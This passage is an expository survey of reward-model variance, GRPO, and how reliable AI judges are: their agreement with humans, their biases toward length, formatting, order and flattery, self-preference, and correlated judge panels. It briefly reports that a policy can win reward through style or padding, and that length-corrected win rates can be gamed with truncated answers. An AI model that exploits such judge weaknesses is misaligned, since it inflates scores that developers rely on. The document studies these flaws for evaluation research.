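(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy like the one in the example, that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while a very inaccurate one is fast. The proof only needs the inaccurate model to score one good answer far above the rest. At almost any level of accuracy some reward models teach well and others badly, so the theorem is no argument against accuracy.

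Multiplying the narrow scores by 50 looks like an easy fix, since only differences between scores matter. But training estimates the direction of improvement from a limited number of sampled answers, and multiplication enlarges the sampling noise too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that it did not change the trends. They put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On such a scale, low variance means that a model spends most of its range on distinctions among answers the policy rarely writes, such as fluent text against gibberish. A different policy might write those answers often, and the same reward model would teach it quickly. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy therefore can't be right for every policy. (Correlation studies test how much this matters in practice.)

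In their main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models and treated another reward model's scores as the truth. A perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.111 improved the policy more slowly than models with on-policy accuracies of 59% to 66% and variances of 0.314 to 0.630. After one pass through the data, true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. These correlations rest on about six reward models, and the researchers built the perfect one to have low variance, so the exact figures mean little.

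The advantage of high variance was also temporary. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise correspondingly. Accuracy also matters more in other uses of a reward model, such as sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, where a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

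### When training divides by the spread of the scores

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which seems to remove the problem. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The narrow scores in the table become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the wide ones become 1.69, −0.56, −0.24 and −0.88. True quality now rises slightly faster with the narrow scores, because their order is correct and their small spread no longer matters.

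This assumes that the scores contain no noise. If each narrow score also had a random error of about 0.05, the errors would be several times larger than the real differences, and division would enlarge both. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports the effect in training. Removing the division improved both win rates and the variety of answers with a learned Bradley-Terry reward, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

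Variance can also be low because the answers rarely differ. When a program marks each answer right or wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5 if the policy succeeds half the time and 0.14 if it succeeds 2% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO, and to its square if GRPO's division by the standard deviation is removed. Other things being equal, the update for a prompt solved 2% of the time is therefore 3.6 times smaller than for one solved half the time under GRPO, and nearly 13 times smaller without the division. If every answer in the group gets the same mark, the policy learns nothing from that prompt under either method.

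*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and Yin, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards speeds up training. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, this helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the results were not statistically distinguishable from those of the alternatives.

The time bound of Razin and colleagues covers exact updates that aren't divided by the standard deviation of rewards. GRPO does divide by it, so the bound doesn't apply directly, although they report that its practical implications hold for GRPO too. With a learned reward model, this division probably makes training noisy instead of slow. Sampling more answers per prompt would reduce the noise.

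## How often AI judges agree with people

Researchers usually check an AI judge by counting how often its verdicts match people's. This percentage is easy to misread because it depends on the answers being graded as well as on the judge.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a person and an AI judge each compare a new assistant with a rival on 100 prompts, once with a close rival and once with a much weaker one. The table uses invented numbers.

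| | Close rival | Weak rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the new assistant | 42 | 88 |
| Both prefer the rival | 40 | 2 |
| Only the person prefers the new assistant | 8 | 4 |
| Only the judge prefers the new assistant | 10 | 6 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.23 |

In 100 comparisons against the weak rival, the person chooses the new assistant 92 times and the judge chooses it 94 times. If they chose independently at those rates, they would both pick the new assistant 86.5% of the time (0.92 × 0.94) and both pick the rival another 0.5%. Agreement expected by chance is therefore 87%. Observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. The person prefers the rival's answer eight times, and the judge agrees in only two of those cases. A judge that always chose the new assistant would reach 92% agreement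 with a kappa of zero.

Kappa can also understate how well raters agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three senior law students to grade GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When marking whether each of four standard steps of legal reasoning was present, the students agreed 97% of the time. Yet kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only 0.14, because the steps were almost always present and chance agreement was about 96%. The sample had too few missing steps to test whether the students would notice one, so the low kappa doesn't show that they can't recognise a step. Raw agreement and kappa are both hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

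### The MT-Bench figure

Much of the early case for AI judges rests on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six models answered 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted it as a tie.

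On the first questions, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures leave out every comparison in which either side declared a tie, which removes about a third of the votes. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Random verdicts would agree 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them. Subtracting those baselines in the way kappa does gives GPT-4 about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. (This isn't quite Cohen's kappa, because it assumes that all verdicts are equally common.)

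The mix of models also raised agreement. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no post-training, and GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. A developer comparing two versions of the same assistant should expect agreement closer to 70%.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by siding with the majority, so GPT-4's 85% against 81% doesn't mean that it judged better than people. Suppose that seven people in ten prefer the warm answer to our nervous speaker. Two random people then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that always picks the warm answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

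Zheng and colleagues summarised their result as over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans, and suggested that AI judges could become a new standard for benchmarks. Later papers repeated the result in that form, but the original study also documented several ways in which judges fail. When labelers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. The labelers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. They may have missed something that GPT-4's explanation pointed out, or they may have deferred to the explanation because it was fluent, and the study can't distinguish the two.

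### What newer studies find

Newer studies cover a much wider range of tasks. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) checked whether the YouTube videos that Gemini 2.5 Pro cites support its claims. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges run locally scored short answers from GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards.

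The studies use different measures, so the last two columns are best compared within a row. Krippendorff's α also corrects for chance agreement and can handle ordered scales. The correlations can range from −1 to 1.

| Study | Task | Items | Human raters | Human-human agreement | Judge-human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Choose the better chat answer | 80 questions | 58 | 81% without ties, 63% with | 85% without ties, 66% with |
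| Meguimtsop and colleagues | Did the model refuse? | 1,000 responses | 3 | κ 0.85 to 0.89 | κ 0.86 and 0.87 |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Does the video support the claim? | 102 and 101 claims | 2 | 88% on 49 shared claims | 80% to 95% |
| Raina and colleagues | How comprehensive is the legal reasoning? | 22 cases | 3 | α 0.09 | Correlation 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Tiwari | Score an answer from 0 to 100 | 300 answers | 9 | Correlation 0.97 | Correlation 0.28 and 0.34 |

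Agreement is highest where the question is narrow and the rater has the evidence at hand. Meguimtsop and colleagues counted a response as compliance if it assisted, enabled or rationalised the misconduct, and as refusal if it declined to help at any level. A rater can settle most cases by reading the response. For the videos, the judges had a transcript to check and written categories for errors in a claim. A question like "How comprehensive is this reasoning, from 1 to 5?" leaves far more to the rater's judgment, and the law students' scores hardly agreed beyond chance.

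Agreement among people also matters because a judge can't closely match several people who contradict one another. But the five studies also differ in their judges and scales, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes. Comparisons within a study are better evidence. Tiwari's judges correlated with people at 0.59 and 0.68 on factual questions, and at 0.16 or less on reasoning and writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, including some it could solve when asked separately. When it first wrote its own solution and then used it as a reference, it failed in only 3 of 20. Raina and colleagues cite a Greek bar exam benchmark on which AI judges matched experts only when given rubrics tied to passages that experts had marked.

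Clear criteria aren't enough, though, and a checkable answer helps only if the judge can check it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers to the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it scored every answer above the official committee's mark and largely overlooked the legal weaknesses the committee had named. Tiwari's two judges also had a rubric, with a description for each 20-point band. On mathematics, LLaMA-3-8B's scores correlated with people's at just 0.03, while Qwen2.5-7B's reached 0.51.

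The final number can also be quite uncertain even when judges agree closely with people. The three judges in the video study each agreed with the two annotators at least 80% of the time, but across all 11,943 claims, the strictest judge found 18.7% unsupported and the most lenient found 3.7%. Much of the gap came from how readily GPT-5.2 called a claim overstated. A single judge's figure therefore reflects that judge's threshold as much as Gemini's accuracy.

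### Consistent judges can still be wrong

An AI judge can score consistently and still disagree with people. Tiwari had each judge score every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of answers, but its scores averaged 23 points above the human ones. Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent, at 92%, but its scores were closer to the human ones, averaging 10 points above them.

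The human ratings in this study deserve some caution because Tiwari doesn't describe the nine raters, and a correlation of 0.97 between individuals scoring open-ended answers out of 100 is remarkably high.

Agreement between different judges is no better as a substitute for human labels. On comprehensiveness, the three judges in the human rights study (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) agreed with one another more (α = 0.41) than the students did (α = 0.09). But each judge's correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges follow a shared model pattern instead of human judgement.

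That conclusion is plausible but stronger than their data support. If we treat 0.09 as the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that scored every analysis perfectly would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48 (the square root of 0.23). Compared with that maximum, 0.33 looks respectable. The calculation is rough, since α isn't exactly what the formula requires, but it shows that much of the mismatch could come from noise in the human scores. The pattern also disappears for conciseness, where the judges' α was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11. All three students and all three judges ranked the three prompting methods in the same order, so a developer who only wanted to choose a prompt would have made the same choice from either group's scores.

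In the misconduct study, too, judges agreed with each other (kappa of 0.94) more than with people. This did little harm there, because their agreement with the human consensus was also high. A developer needs human labels to tell whether judges that agree with each other also agree with people.

### When people reasonably disagree

For the nervous speaker, a majority vote would make "warm" the correct label. A typical person would score 70% against that label, so a judge that scores 70% does as well as a person. On a task where a typical person would score 95%, a judge's score of 70% would be poor. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), replaces the fixed pass mark with a comparison between the judge and the human raters.

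The test needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items. It sets one annotator aside and asks who better matches the remaining ones, that annotator or the AI judge. Let ρ(judge) be the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the annotator does, and ρ(annotator) the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. The judge wins if the data show, with statistical significance, that

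ρ(judge) > ρ(annotator) − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of AI labels. The procedure repeats this for every annotator, adjusts for the number of tests, and passes the judge if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge is closer to the other annotators on 20, the annotator is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.85 and the annotator's is 0.80. With an allowance ε of 0.1, the judge wins, since the t-statistic is about −2.5. If the 20 and 15 were swapped, the judge would still be within the allowance, but 100 items would be too few to establish it, so the judge would not win. Calderon and colleagues found that on nine of their ten datasets, at least one model passed with some choice of prompt.

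Results were less encouraging in a larger study, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the method to data in which different people label different items, as is common with preference pairs. The test draws panels of three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI label, and checks whether disagreement on the panel rises by more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard reasoning prompt. They passed in 95 when each model could use its best prompt, but that figure is somewhat inflated because each model got up to five attempts on the same items.

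The task affected the AI judges' results more than the level of human agreement did. On one dataset, every model failed even though people agreed at an α of 0.90. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between model answers, people agreed at only 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra instead lowered it to 0.24.

A pass means less when annotators barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement (α) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where α is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or speech clips fall below 0.2. A judge also tends to pass if it follows the larger of two groups of annotators and ignores the smaller one. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group if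 the minority's view matters.

Passing the test also means only that the judge is about as good as one more annotator. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), people and models checked pairs of sentences meant to test grammar. The best AI validator matched a single human judge but not a panel of three. A developer who replaces a panel with one model that passed the test could therefore lose accuracy.

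All these comparisons assume that people's labels fully reflect their views, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that they may not. Suppose we ask whether the blunt answer to the nervous speaker is helpful, and half the raters say yes. It could be that half would accept only "yes" and half only "no". It could also be that 40% would accept only "yes", 20% only "no", and 40% either, with three-quarters of that last group choosing "no" because they had to pick one answer. A judge that answers "yes" is acceptable to 50% of raters in the first case and 80% in the second.

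They propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, then comparing the judge with those response sets. They also recommend looking at the decision the judge will be used for, such as which outputs a filter blocks or what win rate a benchmark reports. In a test with five commercial models rating toxicity, the judge that looked best under the usual method performed as much as 34% worse than the one their method selected. That figure comes from a single dataset of online comments. The problem probably extends to helpfulness, where people often have no strong reason to prefer one answer. It also affects statistical corrections for judge error, because these corrections treat forced-choice labels as the truth.

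### Specialised judge models

If general models are uneven judges, an alternative is to train a model specifically for judging. Zheng and colleagues tried this with Vicuna-13B and reported promising early results. JudgeLM (2023), Prometheus (2023) and Prometheus 2 (2024) followed. Prometheus grades answers against criteria that the user writes, and Prometheus 2 can also compare two answers. Lambert observes that documented training recipes make little use of such models.

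A 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which Tiwari cites, found that fine-tuned judges can do well in particular settings but aren't general substitutes for GPT-4. Post-training prompts cover almost everything people ask, so a judge that does worse outside its training tasks is a poor fit. Small models also start at a disadvantage. In tests by Omar and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while Qwen3-8B passed on 4 of 12 and Llama-3.1-8B on 2 of 12. These are general-purpose models, so the tests don't measure how much specialised training would help.

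Convenience probably accounts for much of the rest. General models are already cheap and easy to re-instruct, and developers get a better judge whenever a better model comes out. But benchmarks could make more use of the fact that specialised judges with public weights can be kept fixed. Researchers can rerun an old comparison years later with a judge that makes the same errors as before, which they may not be able to do with a commercial model because the company can update or withdraw it.

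## What changes an AI judge's verdict when quality stays the same

Agreement rates measure how often an AI judge makes mistakes, but not why. To find the causes, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep its quality the same, and count how many verdicts change. For example, they might add a few empty sentences to the worse of two answers and ask the judge to compare them again.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one. A model rewrote both, adding a feature such as length or confidence to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. To test answer order, the researchers put the worse answer first. The table gives the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. The last two columns are for reward models, which score each answer separately, so order doesn't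 apply.

| Change to the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Prometheus 2 7B | Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 66.0% | 11.2% | 30.5% | 51.2% | 15.5% | 38.2% |
| More attractive formatting | 41.1% | 22.1% | 13.7% | 53.2% | 20.4% | 35.2% |
| More confident | 35.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% | 68.4% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Flatters or agrees with the user | 39.7% | 8.1% | 14.8% | 45.4% | 13.7% | 19.8% |
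| Comes first | 52.8% | 9.6% | 9.1% | 30.8% | – | – |

Some of these reversals are noise. Across all twelve changes in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts but corrected 291 mistakes, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 correct verdicts and corrected 118 mistakes, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

The claim that quality stayed the same also depends on an AI judge. Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human preference. Of the 500 pairs rewritten for length, 291 remained. Some of the discarded rewrites probably did change which answer was better. Others may have been discarded because the extra length swayed Gemini, in which case the filter removed the pairs most likely to mislead similar judges.

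### Order, length and formatting

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax-M2 as judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts.

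*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no effect of answer order in five other judges, but it used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues used for MT-Bench, is to count a verdict as a tie if it changes when the answers are swapped.

To test for length bias, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call these ties. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4's score reflects a net difference of six pairs, which could be chance. On 25 further pairs, Soumik cut one answer short so that the longer one was better. Every judge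 chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the judges that favored padded answers could evidently also detect missing content.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Judges compared the same content in markdown, with headings and lists, and in plain prose. The score in favour of markdown was between +0.40 and +0.76 for four judges and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown might be easier to read, so two people also compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the lower end of that range isn't clearly different from the human figure, but the upper end is.

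Reward models show similar preferences. Across the seven that Zhou and colleagues tested, extra length reversed 12.5% to 38.2% of correct rankings, and attractive formatting reversed 20.4% to 50.2%. The two models in the table were equally accurate on the original pairs, at about 83%, but over all the changes one reversed 11% of its correct rankings and the other 23%. A developer therefore can't judge from an accuracy score how easily a policy could win reward through style.

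Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier work on "prefix bias", in which a short opening phrase changes a reward model's preferences. In their own version, they put a statement of gender or race, such as "I am a woman", before the better answer. Gender statements reversed 15% to 35% of the reward models' correct rankings, and race statements reversed 18% to 55%. But such a statement is also an odd and irrelevant way for an assistant to open an answer, so prejudice may not explain all of the reversals. A neutral but equally irrelevant sentence would be a useful comparison.

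### Taking length out of a win rate

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare an assistant's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length affects the result. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

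Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

P(assistant preferred) = sigmoid(assistant + length + instruction)

In the regression, the assistant term represents the assistant's general quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term represents how hard the prompt is. The length term is φ × tanh(d), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh flattens out, additional length has less effect as the difference grows. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

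Suppose the assistant term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the assistant's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The assistant's predicted chance of winning is sigmoid(−0.4 + 0.61), or 55%. Without the length term it is sigmoid(−0.4), or 40%, so the assistant's apparent lead came from length.

With the correction, the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). The higher correlation is encouraging, but Arena voters may also prefer longer answers.

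The main objection is that extra length is sometimes useful. An answer to the nervous speaker might be long because it contains a practice plan, and the regression can't distinguish a plan from padding. It attributes to length whatever tends to come with length in that assistant's answers, and removes the credit for the length and for what came with it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the answers as if they had equal length is a simplifying assumption.

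The length correction can also be gamed. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Penalising large length effects reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. In other work, answers with no content have received high scores from AI judges.

### Hints in the prompt and changes of judge

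A judge's verdict can also change when its prompt suggests which answer to prefer. Without changing either answer, Zhou and colleagues added a statement that most people preferred the worse one. This reversed 8.8% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 43.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, report what looks like a much larger effect. Entity alignment means deciding whether two database records refer to the same thing. Judges scored a system's decision, "match" or "non-match", from 0 to 10. When the researchers flipped the displayed decision without changing the records, scores moved by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs.

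But the judges were asked to rate the displayed decision, so a good judge should change its score when a right decision becomes a wrong one. Ravideshik and Kejriwal therefore also checked the direction of the change. They counted a score as following the label if it fell when "match" became "non-match" or rose when "non-match" became "match". If all the original decisions were right, a careful judge would lower its score every time the label was switched, and so would follow the label in half of a balanced sample. The actual rates ranged from 17% to 80%. All three judges were well above half in only one setting, where the records had nearly identical names. The experiment shows that the label strongly affects scores, but mostly doesn't show that it misleads the judges.

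Replacing the judge can change scores even when the answers and prompt stay the same. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, but no step from one MiniMax release to the next made a statistically significant difference on any of the audit's datasets. Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare five assistants with the same baseline. GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate was 16.7% with Claude 3 Opus as judge, 19.3% with GPT-4 Turbo and 28.9% with Mistral Large, but all three judges ranked the five assistants in the same order. Win rates from different judges therefore aren't comparable, although the ranking can stay the same when the models are far apart.

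### Judges that favour their own answers and students

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models and people. It treats self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own outputs, separately, because a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

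A strong model may also favour its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates cases where the judge's own answer was objectively better from cases where it was worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly on questions the judge had answered badly. Stronger models answered badly less often, but when they did, they favoured their own answers more. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

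Developers can avoid self-preference fairly easily by choosing a judge that isn't one of the models being compared. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) study a less visible version in *Preference Leakage*, in which a judge favours student models trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned copies of a student model on each set of answers, and had the same three models compare the resulting students.

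Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. The preference leakage score averages this excess over the two students. A real difference in quality should move both judges' figures the same way, so the score measures only their disagreement.

For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. In an evenly matched contest, 23.6% would mean that each teacher picks its own student about 62% of the time. The near-zero result doesn't rule out bias in GPT-4o and Llama, because two judges with the same preferences would favour each other's students as much as their own, and the score wouldn't detect it.

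| Condition (GPT-4o and Gemini, Mistral 7B students) | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| Teacher was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Judge is from the teacher's series | 8.9% |
| Judge is from another series in the same family | 2.8% |
| Judge's preference labels used for DPO instead of its answers for SFT | 5.2% |

Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could hardly identify their own students' answers when asked, but a small trained classifier named the right teacher 82% of the time. (Whether students also inherit less visible traits is a matter for training experiments.)

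Two judges could also disagree because they value different real merits, so Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels. GPT-4 chose its student's answer when people preferred another model's at a rate 17.8 points higher than it made the reverse mistake. Asking it to reason first reduced the gap only to 15.6 points, while adjusting its scores with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

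### How many independent votes a panel contains

Several judges can cancel out one another's biases only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested this by sampling each judge several times and taking the majority verdict. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Predictions of the panels' accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 points when they assumed independent errors and 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation. Panels of different models also did worse than independent votes would have.

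If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. They classified how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority of 100 people supplied each correct answer. With ρ at 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent votes would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

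People often disagreed about these sentences, but the result was similar on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where the panel was worth two independent votes and was less accurate than its best member. Weighting the votes by each judge's estimated error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one with independent judges on any dataset. Weighting them to offset correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on another dataset.

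*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges built from five small open models provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, provided only as much as 1.4, because the correlation between them (ρ) was 0.56. Shared errors can make a small lead look conclusive. In 28% of one set of resampled comparisons, a test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair of answers once did not. On mathematics questions, this happened in at most 2% of comparisons.

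The figure for the strongest judges may be too pessimistic. They were 91% to 93% accurate, so many of their apparent errors could come from wrong labels in the benchmark. All three judges would share those errors. If 4% of labels were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent mistakes, the measured correlation would still be about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label noise barely changed the result for the ten small judges, but those judges make far more errors of their own. A panel can also be accurate even when its judges' errors are highly correlated. The three strong judges reached 93.3% by majority vote, against 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven that was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges.

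### From changed verdicts to changed rankings

None of these experiments directly measures how much bias distorts a ranking of real models. The distortion depends on how much the models differ in the feature that sways the judge. Suppose two assistants are equally good, but the judge wrongly prefers a markdown answer in 20% of the comparisons that a plainly formatted answer should win. If only one assistant uses markdown, its win rate rises from 50% to 60%, but if both use it, the win rate stays at 50%.

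Real models also differ in many features at once, and some of those features correlate with quality. Controlling for length moved one version of GPT-4 up 20 places on AlpacaEval, but that shift reflects both less bias and less credit for useful detail. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which they count as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than in the Arena's human voting. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two rankings use different prompts. A better estimate would need people and AI judges to compare the same answers from many current models, both as written and rewritten in a common style.

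## Training experiments that compare human and AI preference labels

An AI labeller that favours markdown or padding can still produce useful training data, because human labels contain errors too and a policy learns from thousands of labels. Researchers test which labels train better policies by training one policy on human preferences and another on AI preferences, then comparing the policies' answers.

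### The early claim of parity

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran an early direct comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They started with published, human-labelled preference pairs covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They then used the company's PaLM 2 Large model to label the same pairs, showing it each pair in both orders to reduce order bias. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and used each reward model to train a copy of the same small policy, PaLM 2 XS, so almost everything except the labels was the same.

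People then graded the policies' answers, with three raters per item. The last column shows the estimated result if the answers had been equally long.

| Human raters' verdicts | Raw | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI-label policy beats starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human-label policy beats starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI-label policy beats human-label policy | 50% | 47% |
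| Helpful dialogue: AI-label policy beats starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human-label policy beats starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI-label policy beats human-label policy | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers from starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers from human-label policy | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers from AI-label policy | 88% | 91% |

Raters showed no significant preference between the policy trained on human labels and the one trained on AI labels for summaries and helpful dialogue. For harmless dialogue, the policy trained on AI labels did significantly better. The non-significant results make a large gap unlikely but can't rule out a small one, because even 1,000 independent comparisons would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

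The policies performed about equally well even though the labels differed substantially. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% versus 79% for summaries, and 68% versus 76% for helpful dialogue). Either the extra accuracy didn't matter for these policies, or the effect was too small for the raters to detect.

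### Whether AI labels add anything to AI answers

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong model's preferences are worth collecting when the same model could write the training answers. Many open models at the time learned from GPT-3.5's answers in SFT and then from GPT-4's preferences. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this recipe with SFT on 10% of their prompts and DPO on the other 90%. For most base models, DPO clearly improved the win rate, sometimes by more than ten points.

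They then skipped the preference stage and fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. This matched or beat the recipe with the preference stage for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the fine-tuning answers, its preference labels added little or nothing. The evaluation should have favoured preference training, because the model that labelled the training pairs also judged the final answers, using the same prompt.

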